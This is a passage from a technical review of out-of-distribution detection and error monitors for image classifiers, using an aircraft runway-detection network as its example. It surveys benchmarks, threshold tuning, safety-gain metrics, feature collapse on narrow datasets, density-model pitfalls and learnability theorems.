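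| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |

Nearest neighbours comes first on the near CIFAR-10 test and second to last on the near ImageNet test. Softmax, the oldest and simplest of the seven methods, comes second on the near ImageNet test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method wins.

OpenOOD v1.5 also corrects several faults in earlier tests. Some OOD sets contained familiar objects, so the team removed 1,203 images from one dataset and 1,305 from another that overlapped with CIFAR-10. A detector that correctly accepted such an image would be marked wrong. In other sets, resizing had left artefacts that made the images trivially easy to spot. Earlier teams had often tuned their detectors on the test images, so OpenOOD v1.5 supplies separate images for tuning.

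Some of the older OOD sets remain in use. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found an image that appears in both ImageNet and Places, a collection of scenes often used as OOD data. When they set a threshold on a simple similarity measure so that 95% of ImageNet's own images passed, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in the traditional OOD sets also passed. Those images may still show unfamiliar objects, but a different label does not guarantee that an image looks different.

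A detector can also score well without recognising new kinds of object, because two datasets usually differ in other ways, such as the cameras or websites their photographs came from. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reduces this problem by using hand-picked classes from the larger collection that ImageNet belongs to, leaving out ambiguous ones. Many modern detectors lost their advantage over older ones on these images, because they had been responding more to changes in image source and style (covariate shift) than to new kinds of object (semantic shift).

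Fog and lens blur are covariate shifts, and it is unclear whether a benchmark should count a blurred picture of a familiar object as OOD. Zhang and colleagues offer a "full-spectrum" version of their test that counts such pictures as familiar, because the network ought to recognise a blurred dog as a dog. All the detectors they tried did much worse on this version. A detector that flags every foggy runway would score badly on it but well on a test that counts fog as OOD.

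The newest benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), is also the hardest. It takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set, so they differ little in source or style from the familiar ones. Across 21 detectors and eight networks, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, so even the best combination accepted almost two thirds of the OOD images. With the best detector for each dataset, one large network had an average FPR95 of 21.2% on other OOD datasets and 65.0% on this one. The detectors also ranked differently. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance were at or near the top for every network, although the original version had come last in the ImageNet columns above. Methods that reshape the features or weights, such as ReAct, were the weakest.

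### When almost every frame is familiar

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD inputs are. This makes them convenient for comparing detectors, but they do not measure how often an alarm is right, which is what a pilot would care about.

Let π be the share of frames that are OOD, *t* the share of OOD frames that the detector catches and *f* the share of familiar frames that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule,

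$$P(\text{OOD} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

A detector's threshold is usually set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, such a detector raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 is OOD and that the detector misses 60% of those, which is slightly better than the best result on Fi-ImageNet-1k. It then catches an average of 1.44 of the 3.6 OOD frames each hour, so about one alarm in 1,250 is correct.

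The same detector looks excellent on a benchmark. Given 45,000 familiar images and the 49,000 from SSB-hard, it would raise 2,250 false alarms and 19,600 correct ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be right. Only π has changed, from 0.0001 in flight to about a half on the benchmark.

Catching more OOD frames at this threshold would not help much. Even if the detector caught all of them, only one alarm in 500 would be right. To make alarms more reliable, *f* has to fall. For half of the alarms to be right while the detector still catches 40% of OOD frames, it could wrongly flag only about one familiar frame in 25,000. Moving the threshold that far would almost certainly make it catch fewer than 40% of OOD frames.

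The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and nobody knows the true rate for a new aircraft system. OOD frames would also arrive in runs, because a camera that is fogged now will probably still be fogged a tenth of a second later. False alarms would cluster for the same reason, so 1,800 flagged frames might amount to far fewer separate interruptions. But the runway network's approach cone is about 3 nautical miles long, and an aircraft flying at 140 knots takes about 77 seconds, or 770 frames, to cross it. A 5% false alarm rate would produce about 38 false alarms per landing.

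### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

Engineers can set a detector's false-alarm rate using only familiar images, but a low rate requires many of them. If the target is one false alarm in 36,000 images, only about three images would be above the threshold in a held-out set of 110,000, the size of LARD 2.0's training set, so the threshold would depend on those three. Testing on familiar images also doesn't measure how many unfamiliar ones the detector will miss.

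In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out that a high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists but doesn't help anyone find it. To test how much this matters, they used three sets of small images, two networks for each set and four monitors for each network (softmax, energy, Mahalanobis distance and a box monitor). They tested each of the 24 monitors against nine threats, such as unknown objects, changed brightness and adversarial attacks (deliberate small alterations that make a network fail). They counted an alarm as correct if the network's answer was wrong.

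For each case they chose the threshold using four different tuning sets:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat to come
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine

A monitor can be tested on familiar images alone, because the network gets some of them wrong and the monitor should reject those.

Dang and colleagues also compared two definitions of the best threshold. One was the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right. In its plain form, it led to a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments, so they rebalanced the tuning data. The other was the geometric mean

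$$g = \sqrt{\text{share of errors caught} \times \text{share of correct outputs accepted}}$$

With two definitions, four tuning sets and 216 combinations of monitor and threat, the study produced 1,728 results.

Tuning the threshold on examples of the expected threat worked best. When the threat wasn't known in advance, tuning on familiar images alone, using the geometric mean, worked better than tuning with examples of other threats. Those threats were so varied that they spread out the scores of both correct and incorrect outputs, which moved the threshold away from the right value for the new threat. Adding examples of the new threat to a tuning set that already contained all the others made no significant difference, because they made up too small a share of the set.

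This casts doubt on many published results. A team that splits its OOD test set in two and tunes on one half gives the detector information about the inputs it will be tested on. Dang and colleagues conclude that we cannot expect comparable performance without that information.

Choosing the threshold by geometric mean also did better than using the customary 95% threshold on measures that balance missed errors against false alarms. An aircraft designer should be careful with that finding, because the geometric mean does not account for how serious a missed error is compared with a go-around. A monitor that catches 60% of errors and accepts 95% of correct outputs has a geometric mean of 0.75. One that catches 80% and accepts 80% scores higher, at 0.80, although it rejects four times as many correct outputs.

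### A perfect detector that misses errors

Besides arguing that monitors should be judged by errors, Guérin and colleagues tested whether detectors that find unfamiliar inputs well also catch a network's mistakes.

The experiments used three familiar datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Each was paired with nine OOD datasets. Three contained unknown objects, three contained copies of the familiar images with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three contained adversarial attacks. Testing these 27 OOD datasets with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

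The team first simulated a perfect OOD detector by flagging exactly the images they knew to be OOD, then counted how many of the network's errors this caught. In the 18 scenarios with unknown objects, which should suit it best, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. It missed a larger share under covariate shift and adversarial attack, where it also rejected many correct answers.

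The 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. If a network that is right on 93% of familiar images is tested on 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 of unknown objects, it makes 700 errors on the familiar images and necessarily gets all the others wrong. The perfect detector misses the 700, or 6.5% of all errors. If only one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the network makes about 700 errors on familiar images for every one on an unfamiliar image, and the same detector misses 99.9% of errors. Where unfamiliar inputs are rare and the network is far from perfect, the published figure greatly understates the share of errors that OOD detection misses.

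Guérin and colleagues then ran six real monitors through all 54 scenarios: the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor, softmax and energy, and the last two again with ReAct. They compared each pair statistically, once on finding OOD images and once on finding errors, and the results differed. For example, the box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding OOD images. ReAct's benefit was clearest on the error task. Someone choosing a monitor from the OOD results alone could easily have picked one that catches fewer errors.

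For the monitors with adjustable thresholds, the team used the threshold that gave the best F1 score, so these comparisons don't show how hard that threshold is to find.

In the same study, building a box monitor only from correctly classified training images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. For one network, this meant leaving out 127 of its 50,000 training images.

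### Should a monitor reject an input that the network gets right?

Guérin and colleagues' results strengthen the case for judging monitors by the errors they catch. These errors can be counted on any benchmark with labelled images.

An input can deserve rejection even when the output happens to be right, because outside the operational design domain (ODD) a correct bounding box on one frame gives little assurance about the next. Dario and colleagues define their model scope entirely inside the ODD. They accept that a network may generalise beyond the ODD, but they exclude those cases because such inputs should never reach the network.

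Counting errors is also limited because it requires labelled examples, which engineers can collect only for conditions they have thought of. A monitor may catch nearly every error in a test set of fog, glare and blur but still miss those caused by a cracked lens. OOD detection is at least designed to catch unforeseen conditions, though benchmarks show that it often misses them.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested detectors separately on recognising OOD images and on finding the network's errors on familiar images. The results suggest that a detector good at one task isn't necessarily good at the other. Softmax distinguished the network's correct answers from its wrong ones on familiar images with an AUROC of 85%. It separated OOD images from correctly classified familiar images with an AUROC of 91%, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 68%.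 GRAM, which uses statistics of the features at many layers, scored 90% on OOD detection whether the familiar images were classified correctly or not, but only 50%, which is chance level, at finding errors among familiar images.

An aircraft should probably enforce the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) separately from catching the network's errors inside it. Rules can enforce the limits whatever the network would have answered, and evaluators should not count those rejections as mistakes. Inside the ODD, where labelled images are available, a better measure is how many errors a detector catches and how many correct outputs it rejects. A separate check for strange inputs can still run alongside, as in Dario and colleagues' design.

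### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, a companion paper from the same group, propose three measures for this purpose. In the simplest version, every error is equally dangerous. For *n* test images, let *f*(*x*ᵢ) be the network's output, *y*ᵢ the right answer, and *m*(*x*ᵢ) equal to 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 if it does not. The bold **1** counts an image when the condition in brackets holds. Then

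$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq y_i,\; m(x_i)=1\big]$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq y_i,\; m(x_i)=0\big]$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)= y_i,\; m(x_i)=1\big]$$

Safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor catches an error, residual hazard is the share on which it misses one, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct output. Suppose a runway network is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 150 of those along with 80 correct ones. The safety gain is then 15%, the residual hazard 5% and the availability cost 8%.

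Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate, here 20%. Dividing the safety gain by that rate gives the share of errors caught, 75%. Dividing the availability cost by the share of correct outputs gives the false-alarm rate, 10%. Engineers can therefore convert between the three shares and the usual measures, but the three shares also show how much danger remains. A monitor that catches 75% of errors leaves a residual hazard of 5% with this network, but only 0.05% with a network that is wrong on one image in 500.

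Errors are rarely equal in practice. Reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 is worse than reading a limit of 30 as 20. The general version therefore replaces the counts with a safety return *R*, a number for how safely events unfold after each output:

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(R_{\text{with monitor}}(x_i) - R_{\text{without monitor}}(x_i)\Big)$$

Residual hazard compares the monitored system with one whose network is always right. Availability cost compares mission progress with and without the monitor.

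The choice of return can change the verdict on a monitor. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated car drove through a city until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. A monitor checked the pedestrian detector and stopped the car if it found low contrast or boxes that appeared implausibly. The team ran the scene 53 times with different image faults. The monitor did well when scored frame by frame, catching 76% of the errors with an availability cost of 6.5%. But when scored by what happened to the car, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%.

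Part of that loss arises because the simulation ended each run at the first emergency stop. But a landing is similar if a single alarm triggers a go-around. With 770 frames per approach, a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% per frame would abort more than half of all approaches if the alarms were independent. Fewer would be aborted if the alarms clustered, but the per-frame rate is still a poor guide to how often the aircraft could land.

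False alarms can also reduce safety directly. The paper's third example is a drone that has lost its position and must choose an emergency landing zone from a camera image. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on how many unsafe zones it rejected, but about a third when scored on where the drone would come down, because it sometimes rejected the only good zone. On some images the safety gain was negative, which the simple version of the formula cannot show.

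Dario and colleagues use the simple version for their runway monitors. They count an image as an error if the network misses the runway or draws any box that doesn't match a runway. This works for comparing monitors, but it leaves out the consequences of a go-around.

### Rankings that change with the network

Recent studies give little support for choosing a detector from a published ranking, even when the task stays the same.

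Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. These included training with blended or distorted images and with adversarial attacks. Across eight OOD datasets, the kind of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. ReAct and several similar methods did best, or nearly so, on the standard recipe, which is probably the one their inventors used.

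Training a more accurate network did not reliably improve detection. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard network's 76%, then declined very slightly on average, though some detectors got much worse. Training methods that raise accuracy can push features closer together, which removes some of the differences that detectors rely on.

GRAM came second of the 21 detectors by average rank in Krumpl and colleagues' study, but it was among the weakest in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results, with an AUROC of 62% on the near group. The studies used different test sets, and Krumpl and colleagues included some very unusual images, such as handwritten digits, which may explain part of the gap.

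Changing the subject of the images can matter even more. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors built on vision-language models, using each of 17 datasets in turn as the familiar one. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. On ImageNet, maximum concept matching had an FPR95 of 60%, and a score that uses only the strongest match between the image and a class name had 73%. On a dataset of bird species, the strongest-match score did better, with 2% against 23% for concept matching. Replacing the underlying model while keeping the same images changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 cases.

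Their explanation is similar to the difference between softmax and energy. Some detectors measure how strongly an image matches its best class, others measure how far that class stands out from the rest, and which measure is informative depends on the subject. They therefore propose a combined detector that raises an alarm if either signal, or the original score, is unusually low compared with familiar images. On five standard tests, this reduced the average FPR95 of concept matching from 43% to 31%, which means it still accepts almost a third of OOD images. The choice of original detector also mattered much less, as the gap between the best and worst of five shrank from 30 percentage points to 3. De la Jara and colleagues recommend retesting a detector whenever the model or subject changes, and reporting its worst result along with the average.

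Repeated testing uses a lot of resources and requires OOD images that resemble those the system will encounter. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for an alternative in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, comparing 22 scores on two kinds of network. On a conventional image network, energy and similar scores did best when the OOD images were close to the familiar ones, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew more distant. On a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the best scores were mostly those that, like ViM, measure what remains of the features after removing the usual patterns.

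They then took eight measurements of how tightly a network's features cluster by class, and trained a program to predict from these alone which scores would work, so it needed no OOD images for the new network. When they moved from one conventional architecture to another, the program's shortlist of about eight scores included a much better option than the best single score used everywhere. That option reduced the gap to the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. The method did not carry over to less closely related networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

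## Why do detectors miss unfamiliar inputs?

A badly chosen threshold explains some misses, and a detector that suits one network may not suit another. Li and colleagues argue that many misses have a deeper cause. Most detectors compute their scores from a network trained only to tell its classes apart. This training does not require the network to keep the details that would mark an input as new, and no scoring formula can recover details the network has discarded.

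Li and colleagues' argument covers both main families of scores. Feature distances measure how far the network's internal description of an image is from its descriptions of the training images. Confidence and energy measure how clearly the image fits one of the known classes. Both kinds of score are often related to the probability that the image came from a different source, but neither is that probability. Li and colleagues think researchers are measuring the wrong things. They don't think detection is hard in itself, since anybody can tell a dog from a truck.

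### Features that do not record the difference

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. After it reached 95% accuracy, they showed it dogs. Dogs share most of the traits that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, such as fur and ears, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

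To find out how much this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues used four classifiers trained on ImageNet and three sets of OOD images. For each combination, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both familiar and OOD features. No real detector has such examples, so the oracle's AUROC on held-out images estimates the best that any feature-based detector could do. The oracle still made many mistakes on the harder OOD sets, which Li and colleagues attribute to indistinguishable features.

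The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, mainly because it uses every feature, including the irrelevant ones. Suppose a network has 2,048 independent features, each contributing 1 on average to the squared distance of a familiar image. Under a Gaussian model, the totals for familiar images average 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64. An unfamiliar image that is three standard deviations off on five features and ordinary on the rest would total only about 40 more than average, which is within the normal variation. On those five features alone, it would score 45 against an average of 5, and any sensible threshold would detect it.

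Li and colleagues measured this effect by analysing the familiar and OOD features together and keeping only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the useful directions depend on the OOD images. On one transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. ViM and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance select directions using familiar images alone, and they gave little or no improvement on the transformers.

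The oracle's error is a good estimate of how much information is missing, but it isn't proof, so Li and colleagues go a little too far in calling the error irreducible. The oracle's boundary through the feature space can only be flat, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors have curved boundaries, which might separate some images that the oracle could not.

### Networks trained on one kind of scene

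The networks in those experiments were trained on a wide variety of objects, whereas a runway network is trained only on runways seen from the air. A narrow training set seems to make the problem worse.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a theoretical reason. Divide an image into class features *x*ᵧ, which determine the right label, and domain features *x*_d, which show what kind of image it is (an X-ray, say, or a satellite photograph). If all the training images are X-rays, knowing that an image is an X-ray does nothing to predict the disease. A network that compresses its input as far as the task allows will therefore end up with features *z* for which

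$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

where *I* is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Real networks don't compress perfectly, so the theorem describes a limit that they may approach.

The team tested the idea on 11 narrow datasets, including satellite images, slides of colon tissue and playing cards. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset to supply unfamiliar images from the same domain, and took images from different domains from sets of handwritten digits, house numbers, chest X-rays and others. The table gives averages for a ResNet-50, excluding one outlying dataset. Each figure is the percentage of familiar images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images, which is OpenOOD's convention.

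| Detector | New class, same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Nearest neighbours on pretrained features | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Pretrained filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3 | 2.5 |

Although handwritten digits look nothing like slides of colon tissue, the softmax detector had to reject 38% of the slides to catch 95% of the digits. The fourth row uses the small version of DINOv2, a Meta network trained on a broad collection of unlabeled images. Its features made images from other domains easy to catch, but new classes within the domain were harder to catch than in any row above, because DINOv2 had never learned the fine distinctions between tissue types. In the last row, DINOv2 first rejects images from the wrong domain, and a detector using the task network's own features then checks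 the rest.

In a follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied how the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 vary between images. On six of eight narrow datasets, nearly all the variation lay in about as many directions as there were classes. Training had removed almost all variation in the other directions, for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Starting from DINOv2 did not prevent this, because further training on a narrow dataset gradually had the same effect on its features.

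Their remedy adds a second training task, in which the network predicts the part of DINOv2's representation of each image that is unrelated to the image's class. DINOv2 is used only during training, so the finished network runs no slower. This lowered the false-alarm rate on images from other domains by 11.6 percentage points for the Mahalanobis distance, 10.8 for ViM and 12.9 for nearest neighbours, without reducing classification accuracy.

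Both papers tested classifiers. A runway detector has to predict a bounding box as well as a class, which may force it to keep more information about the image. But it learns from one kind of scene and usually has only one class, so its designers have good reason to check what information it keeps.

### The Invisible Gorilla effect

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that small artefacts are often harder to detect when they look stranger. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice somebody in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

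The main tests used a classifier that labels photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Anthony and colleagues trained it only on clean photographs, then tested detectors on photographs containing ink marks or colour charts, which dermatologists sometimes leave in the frame. They annotated 11,355 images across three public datasets by the colour of the mark or chart. They ran 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, using 3,795 settings in all, and trained each network 25 times.

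The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though lesions are reddish and black ink looks less like anything in the training data. Nearest neighbours had an AUROC of about 86% on red ink and 70% on green, purple and black ink. Averaged over the ink and chart tests, the AUROC of feature-based detectors was 7.1 percentage points lower when the artefact's colour differed from the lesion's, compared with 1.5 points lower for detectors based on the network's output or last features.

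Despite their smaller loss, output-based detectors are not always the better choice. On ink of dissimilar colours, their median AUROC was about 72%, compared with 64% for feature-based detectors. But on colour charts of dissimilar colours, no output-based detector exceeded 77%, while most feature-based detectors were above 80%.

The photographs with red ink might also have been unusual in other ways, so the team digitally recoloured the charts, turning red ones black and black ones the colour of skin lesions. Most detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured versions. The team also trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on chest X-rays, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis distance was better at catching bright squares than dark ones. When the team darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the network, it became better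 at catching dark squares.

Their explanation resembles Li and colleagues' account of irrelevant features. Colour tends to change the features along directions in which familiar images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight, so a large change of colour adds little to the score. The correlation between a direction's variance and its sensitivity to colour was 0.47, so this is probably only part of the cause.

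The suggested remedy is to find the five directions most sensitive to the artefact's colour and remove them before computing the distance. Anthony and colleagues found the directions using colour charts and tested the remedy on ink, where the gap between colours shrank noticeably for several detectors. Randomly changing the colours of the training images was less reliable. It narrowed the gap for some detectors but widened it for others, and the strongest version reduced accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

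The missed artefacts also reduced the classifier's accuracy, by 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 on images with black ink. We don't know whether runway networks behave the same way, but a designer should not assume that an orange vehicle on a grey runway is easy to detect just because it stands out to a person. The remedy requires knowing in advance that colour is the problem.

### Uncertainty between known classes

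Detectors that rely on output scores can also miss unfamiliar inputs because a classifier's confidence reflects how hard it is to choose a label. That choice can be easy for an unfamiliar image and hard for a familiar one.

Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one official label. Li and colleagues found that networks were rightly much less certain about these than about other familiar images. But when they compared only these photographs with OOD images, the AUROC fell to about 60%. A distant runway less than ten pixels wide might also be hard to distinguish from OOD images, since it is a normal sight at the start of an approach but hard to locate.

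Accepting an unfamiliar input as familiar is more dangerous than rejecting a familiar one. When a small network trained on cars and trucks was shown dogs, it labelled them as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images, and every output score tested on them did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart.

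Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three OOD sets with four output scores, and each score had an average FPR95 above 60%. For softmax it was 66.5%, meaning that the detectors accepted about two thirds of the OOD images on average. On ImageNet-OOD, a ResNet-18 with softmax accepted 83%. The largest network, a version of DINOv2, still accepted between 45% and 56%, depending on the score.

### Attempts at repair

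Li and colleagues went through the usual proposals for fixing these problems and found that each helps in some cases.

Combining features with outputs should help if the two kinds of score fail on different images. The team tested ViM and a simple sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores. The sum helped some networks detect textures, but on the other two OOD sets neither method was consistently better than the scores it combines. If an image of a dog produces the features of a cat, it also produces the logits of a cat, because the network computes the logits from the features, so both kinds of score can fail on the same image.

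*Outlier exposure* changes the training. Along with ordinary images, the network sees a collection of outliers and learns to give every class the same probability on them. The training procedure minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{familiar}}\,\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\,\ell\big(f(x'), u\big)$$

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, *u* is the uniform distribution over the classes and α sets the weight of the second term. With α = 0.5, this improved a ResNet-18's detection of most kinds of unknown object. It did not help with handwritten digits, which looked too different from the outliers used in training.

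More seriously, the network's accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered or differently sourced images, and it also fell on ordinary images. This could be a bad trade-off for a runway network. A network that stays accurate in fog is more useful than one that has learned to give low confidence to anything unusual, particularly if the fallback is a go-around.

Ensembles measure a different kind of uncertainty, which arises when limited data leave several networks equally plausible. Li and colleagues note that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs don't become any rarer. To demonstrate this, they treated only the last layer of a classifier as uncertain and fitted it to more and more images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. Detection got worse, approaching that of a single network. The result is weaker evidence against ensembles of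 complete networks, because networks trained from different starting points could agree on every familiar image and still disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Another proposal is to add a class for "anything else", which works when its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

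Training larger networks on more varied data helps, but the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 model, and the best real detector performed much worse than the oracle. Some apparent progress also came from overlap between datasets. AUROC rose sharply for networks whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images.

### Why a correct density model can be a worse detector

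A density model avoids the classifier altogether. If classifiers were the whole problem, a perfect density model should solve it.

Li and colleagues offer a one-dimensional counterexample. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and OOD inputs follow N(2,1). An engineer models the familiar data as N(μ,1) and flags an input *x* when its density is low, which happens when *x* is far from μ. Under the correct model, with μ = 0, an OOD input at 1 has a higher density than a familiar input at −1.5 because it is closer to the mean.

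The AUROC follows from a short calculation. Let *X* be a familiar input and *Y* an OOD one. The detector ranks them correctly when *Y* is further from μ:

$$(Y-\mu)^2 > (X-\mu)^2 \iff (Y-X)(Y+X-2\mu) > 0$$

The two factors are independent normal variables with variance 2, and the product is positive when both have the same sign. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(\mu) = \Phi(\sqrt2)\,\Phi\big(\sqrt2(1-\mu)\big) + \Phi(-\sqrt2)\,\Phi\big(-\sqrt2(1-\mu)\big)$$

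The correct model has an AUROC of about 85.5%. A wrong model with μ = −1 has an AUROC of 91.9%, and as μ goes to minus infinity the AUROC approaches Φ(√2), about 92.1%. Moving μ in this direction improves detection even though it makes the model fit the familiar data worse.

The reason is that the best score is a ratio of densities:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})} = e^{2x-2}$$

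This always increases with *x*, so the ideal detector flags large values and accepts small ones. Moving μ far to the left produces the same ranking.

The wrong model does better only because whoever chose it knew where the OOD inputs would be. If the OOD inputs followed N(−2,1) instead, the model with μ = −1 would do no better than guessing, and the one with μ far to the left would have an AUROC of about 8%. The correct model would still have 85.5%, so it is a reasonable choice for an engineer who doesn't know which side the OOD inputs will be on. A better density model is not necessarily a better detector, because it still lacks information about the OOD inputs.

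Density also depends on how one chooses to describe the data, a difficulty that Le Lan and Dinh (2020) examine in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For example, squares whose sides are spread evenly between 1 and 3 metres all have the same density when described by side length, but when they are described by area, a square with 1-metre sides has three times the density of one with 3-metre sides. A detector with a threshold on density could therefore treat the same squares differently depending on the description. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based detection relies on strong assumptions that its users seldom state.

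In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained three kinds of density model on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles. All three assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), this happens particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

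One proposed fix was to test whether an image is typical instead of probable. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution have a length close to 100. The zero vector has the highest density, but one would never expect to draw a vector like it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flagged inputs whose likelihood was unusually high or low, which caught the OOD images in several of the difficult cases.

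Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on what one measures. The zero vector has a very unusual length, but its coordinates average 0, as expected. Their tests also found no steady link between a good density model and good detection. Models that fitted celebrity faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) takes advantage of this by using generative models that are only partly trained, and reports better detection with scores from their individual layers.

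### When is detection learnable?

The one-dimensional example also shows why no method can work for every kind of OOD input. Suppose half of all inputs are OOD. If the OOD inputs follow N(2,1), the best rule is to raise an alarm above 1, which is wrong 16% of the time. If they follow N(−2,1), the best rule is to raise an alarm below −1, and the first rule is wrong 58% of the time. The training data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on familiar examples cannot determine which rule to use.

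*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of reasoning into general theorems. The theorems concern collections of pairs, each made up of a familiar distribution and an OOD distribution. Detection is learnable in this sense if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best rule available to it for every pair in the collection. If the collection contains all possible pairs, detection is not learnable, because the two distributions in some pairs overlap.

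Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn to detect OOD inputs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this is little reassurance. Fang and colleagues find detection more promising when OOD images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

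In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask what extra assumptions would be enough to make OOD detection learnable. One is that every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar input. Their algorithm accepts an input only if it could not be OOD in any situation consistent with the training data. Under this assumption, the algorithm is a form of nearest-neighbour detector that accepts every input within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples accumulate.

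The number of examples a detector needs depends on the data. If the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited width, the same number is enough for every allowed distribution, but that number can be enormous. Filling a ten-dimensional cube ten times as wide as τ would take billions of examples, and images have far more than ten dimensions. Real images occupy only a small part of that space, so a useful detector may need far fewer. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and benchmarks are easier than the worst case.

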